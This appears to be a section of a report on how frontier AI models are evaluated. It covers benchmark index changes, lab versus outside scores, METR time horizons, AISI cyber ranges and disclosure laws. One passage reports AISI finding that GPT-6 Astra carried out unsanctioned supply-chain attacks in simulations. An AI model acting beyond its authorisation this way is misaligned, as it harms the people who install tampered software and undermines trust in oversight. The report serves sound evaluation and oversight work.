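| Artificial Analysis | General ability, cost and speed | Yes, for Astra and Claude Fable 5 | Subscribers, clients and investors | Scores for most leading models, but not its private tasks |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, other benchmarks and long-term trends | Sometimes | Donors, and clients including OpenAI | Its own runs, but few FrontierMath problems |
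| ARC Prize | Learning in unfamiliar puzzles and games | Yes, for Astra | Donors | Scores and costs, but not its private games |
| METR | Long tasks and risks from autonomous models | Yes, for GPT-5 and some others | Donors | Its own reports, which a lab may have to approve |
| AISI | Hacking, biology, chemistry and unsafe behaviour | Often, by agreement with the lab | British taxpayers | Results it considers safe to release |
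| CAISI | Abilities relevant to national security | By agreement with the lab | American taxpayers | A selection of its results |

Evaluators with the deepest access tend to have the least freedom to publish. Anyone with an account can run a benchmark and publish a poor score. But an evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to read a model's hidden reasoning or switch off its safety filters, and usually has to accept confidentiality terms. Both kinds of testing are necessary, because evaluators without special access can't detect some of the most serious problems.

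### One model, four versions of an index

At launch, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. The evaluator's summary, quoted by Willison, put both at 61. But in OpenAI's table, Astra led Sol by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks), 23.3 on AutomationBench (business workflows) and 42.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research).

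These results are compatible because the index then consisted mostly of other tests. It had no test of computer use or hacking, where OpenAI reported some of its largest gains. It still included GPQA Diamond, on which Sol had already scored 94.6% in OpenAI's table, so Astra could gain little there. It also used an older, easier version of Terminal-Bench.

Astra did worse than Sol on at least one test, scoring about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, which covers office tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Taking fewer turns costs less but may make the work less thorough.

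The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from the index, added AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents), and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Astra's lead over Sol rose to four points. Artificial Analysis announced the next version on X, which introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a private set of AutomationBench tasks. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks the index on his website, dates version 5 to about 1 November.

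| Index version | In use from (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | – | – | – | 4 |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | 53 | 47 | 53 | 6 |
| 5 | About 1 November | 57 | – | 49 | – |

Astra's score was lower in November than at launch because the new versions had harder tests, which lowered every model's score. When version 4.3 replaced 4.1.1, Sol lost about 14 points, Fable 5.1 about 13 and Astra eight. Fable 5.1 also went from leading Astra by 4.5 points in August's version to tying with it in 4.3 and trailing it by eight in version 5, although Anthropic and OpenAI had released no new version of either model.

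A composite score can also hide a large improvement. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of version 5. The company converts its Elo rating to a share of the maximum with this formula:

share = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000

Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons. The formula converts that lead to 4.5 points on the test, which has a weight of 15%, so it adds only 0.7 points to the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so Astra's 19-point gain in the company's September tests would add 1.9 points.

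Guessing less can raise a model's total score. AA-Omniscience records how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Astra on 51%. The guess rate has a weight of 5% in the total, so this difference adds two points to Astra's score. A firm that wants a model to admit ignorance would value the improvement highly, while a firm that only runs agents against automatic tests might not care, but neither could identify it from the total alone.

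### Do outside scores agree with the labs'?

Outside testers confirmed OpenAI's main claim about Astra's skill at command-line work, but other results differed more.

| Test | OpenAI: Astra | OpenAI: Sol | Artificial Analysis: Astra | Artificial Analysis: Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 59% | 40% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSWE | 74.1% | 72.7% | 68% | 72% |

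On Terminal-Bench, the results agree closely even though the testers used different software. Artificial Analysis used a minimal harness for the scores in the table. When it ran the models in OpenAI's Codex instead, it measured 56% for Astra and 37% for Sol. The three measurements of Astra range from 56% to 59%, which is about as close as could be expected on a test with only 66 tasks.

The two testers report very different AutomationBench scores, probably because they measured different things. Artificial Analysis uses private tasks and gives partial credit as long as the model breaks no rules. Partial credit raises both models' scores and can narrow the gap between them, because the weaker model gets credit for work it nearly finished. Both testers still put Astra well ahead.

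The outside test on DeepSWE puts the models in the opposite order, with Sol four points ahead. With 113 tasks, chance could produce either lead. Together, the two results are good evidence that Astra and Sol are close on this benchmark, but they give little evidence of which is better.

OpenAI's next launch did less well in outside tests. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on a separate index of coding agents. On that coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. OpenAI had promised better results on demanding tasks, so a developer who upgraded a coding agent to get them could have been disappointed.

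Outside evidence supports OpenAI's claim of a large advance in hacking. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither solved any in the hardest group. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. In the three groups where the models solved any challenges, Astra's success rate was between two and five times Sol's, less than the sevenfold difference on OpenAI's own test of recent software flaws.

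The most important disagreement concerns behaviour. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, and in OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, since the tests put the model in different situations. But a buyer who relied on the launch post would have concluded that Astra generally respects limits better than its predecessors, and AISI's result is a good reason to doubt that.

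A third-party score is sometimes much lower than a lab's because the tester could not use the lab's best setup. This may partly explain why Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released o3 on FrontierMath, after OpenAI had announced more than 25%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation. The model had also changed between the two tests, and OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's, but the announcement emphasised the higher one. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI's score was false.

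Other scores reported by labs have held up well, including the GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI checked. A lab has few ways to help its model on a multiple-choice test, but scores on agent tasks depend on the tools, limits and number of attempts. Outside results are therefore most needed for agent tests, which labs now emphasise.

### Time horizons and the shortage of hard tasks

Benchmark percentages become uninformative as models approach 100%. METR avoids this ceiling by measuring how long a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

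METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which falls as tasks get longer. In a simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and the model itself might finish in minutes.

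METR's time-horizon measure is easy to misunderstand. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model would fail half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean it could replace someone for most of a working day. The tasks also come mainly from software work and have clear criteria for success. *Against the METR graph*, from the news site Transformer, notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph alone can't support that, since most office work involves colleagues, changing goals and results that nobody can check automatically.

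METR also has trouble finding tasks that are long enough. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its estimated time horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and a few extra successes can change the estimate by hours. METR added longer tasks in a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1.

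The revision made the trend harder to follow. Costa compared seven models measured with both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If one model's horizon was twice another's in the old version, it would be about 2.3 times the other's in the new one. Because the comparison used only seven models, the true difference between the scales could be almost nothing or nearly twice this estimate. Someone who joined the two series without a correction could mistake part of the change in scale for faster progress.

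In its November 2026 report, METR concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to test. It estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, which implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months since then. Progress therefore seems to have accelerated, though the change of tasks makes this less certain.

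Longer tasks cost much more to prepare. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 27 hours each and three people to attempt each one, it would have to pay for 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work. By the time it finished, the tasks might be too easy for the best model. METR also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. The remaining differences are more in work that is hard to score, where experts may disagree about whether a model did well.

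The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also had trouble measuring how well models can hack. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so models that make good use of longer attempts might have done better with a higher limit.

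The institute also builds whole simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps per attempt. Recording partial progress is useful because a test that counted only complete successes would treat a model that reached step 31 the same as one that failed at the start.

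The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models broke into a company network much better protected than the earlier one in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models, which is valuable because OpenAI otherwise judged for itself whether its models met that threshold.

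The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary customer could not ask Astra to do this. But nobody had deliberately planted a way into the network, and both models did original security research to enter it. Because both always succeeded, AISI can't use this network to tell which is the better hacker and will need a harder one for the next model.

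### What published scores leave out

A second organisation can check a score only if it knows how the first one ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models to see whether the basic test settings were reported. For ordinary benchmarks, it required only the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls randomness. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

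Of the 213 results for GPT-5, which came from 19 organisations, 202 (95%) also lacked at least one of the two settings. Only 27 of the results came from OpenAI, so other organisations were responsible for most of the omissions. But in the 180 cases across the collection where a lab and an outsider both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the labs gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about 17%.

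The 95% figure somewhat overstates the problem for reasoning models. OpenAI doesn't let developers choose GPT-5's temperature, so a tester has no temperature setting to report. The two-item list also leaves out reasoning effort, which can matter far more. A report could satisfy the list without showing whether GPT-5 reasoned for two seconds or ten minutes. The study is good evidence that testers document their work badly, but counting missing settings doesn't show how much each omission matters.

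Differences between published scores are more worrying. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. That is a gap of 71 problems, far more than chance would produce. The testers may have used different effort levels, output caps or graders, but nobody can tell which without the settings. Depending on which score they saw, someone choosing a model for a tutoring product might conclude that GPT-5 fails about one problem in seven or one in ninety.

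Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different parties can rarely be compared, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That share may overstate the problem, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, and the threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test with 66 tasks, two careful testers could easily differ by five points.

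Some apparent disagreements may come from using the same label for different models. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the study lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2". Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and a small model could easily score 40 points below a large one. If the two scores belong to different sizes, labeling each score with the model's size would resolve the conflict without rerunning the test.

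The study also found that agent tests were the most likely to have only the labs' own scores. This was true of 15.1% of the pairs for agent tests, compared with 0.8% for safety tests. Agent tests are expensive and their results depend heavily on the harness, so they most need a second measurement.

### What the law requires at release

Three sets of rules apply to frontier releases, or soon will.

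| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a summary of the risk report | Test documentation on request, a risk report from labs that signed the code, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments from the largest labs | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
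| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Labs must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. The Act also requires labs to document their tests and results and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

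Labs can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A lab that follows the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale, and normally has independent evaluators test the model. The lab must publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out commercial secrets. Outsiders might therefore see very little of even a thorough report.

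SB 53 requires labs to disclose more to the public. It covers labs that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the day of release, the lab must publish the model's intended uses, supported languages, output types and any general restrictions on its use. Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Labs can make these disclosures in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

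New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the state agreed to make it similar to California's law. The act will require large labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It had no legal effect on releases from September to November 2026, though labs could prepare for it.

These laws deal with risk and place few requirements on claims about performance. OpenAI could have launched Astra without publishing any coding, mathematics or office-work scores and still met its duties to the public under them. If it does publish such scores, the laws don't require it to state the effort level, include unfavourable tests or let anyone repeat the measurement. The EU's test documentation, which customers can't read, could help officials notice a misleading table.

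SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could cover a lab's lie about whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, but not an exaggerated lead on a test of making slides. A customer or regulator challenging the exaggeration would have to rely on ordinary law against deceptive advertising, which was not written for benchmark tables and is hard to apply to phrases such as "the world's most intelligent".

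The two kinds of claim overlap in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses Astra's reported 100% score on ExploitBench to promote the model to defenders, and also as part of the evidence for its Critical rating. A lab may want such a score to look high to defenders but low to people assessing the model's risk. The law focuses more on risk, so it helps outsiders check only a few rows of a launch table, and most of the others are left to voluntary checks.

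### What labs still withhold, and why

Labs disclose little beyond what the law requires. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, scored companies out of 100 for what they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average was 40, and that six major companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models. No major company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which is the fact readers most need to judge whether contamination raised a score.

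Public estimates of training computation have become particularly hard to find. Of the 27 closed models in Costa's sample, 19 have no estimate, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 models with published weights have one. Because of this secrecy, forecasters can't tell whether a better model came from better methods or more computation. It could also be harder for outsiders to check whether a model exceeds the thresholds in the new laws.

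Labs keep information secret mainly for security and competitive reasons. Publishing a working attack that a model wrote in a test would help criminals, and publishing the prompts that defeated its safeguards would help people misuse it. Disclosing a model's size, data and training methods would help rivals. These risks are real. IBM scored 95 on the same index, so a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM doesn't compete for the top of the benchmark tables.

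Evaluators also keep some tasks private, because labs can train on public ones. Private tasks made up 45% of version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Readers have to trust that these tasks are sound, even though older coding benchmarks have had faults.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for safety claims in research papers. Authors would publish their evidence when that is safe, and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If that is also too dangerous, they could describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The proposal would not apply to a lab's launch post. It also depends on finding qualified, independent reviewers, and few people outside the labs know enough about testing frontier models.

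Anthropic has already promised to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give outside reviewers fuller versions. For Claude Mythos Preview, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI published its own results. But Vishwarupe and colleagues object that key sections remained redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the main safety findings. They consider this the most cooperative release they could find, so most other labs' releases probably disclose less.

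Neither reason for secrecy applies to all the omissions. A footnote to Astra's launch table could give the effort level, number of attempts, output cap and margin of error for each score. These details would not help a hacker, and a competitor could estimate them by buying access to the model.
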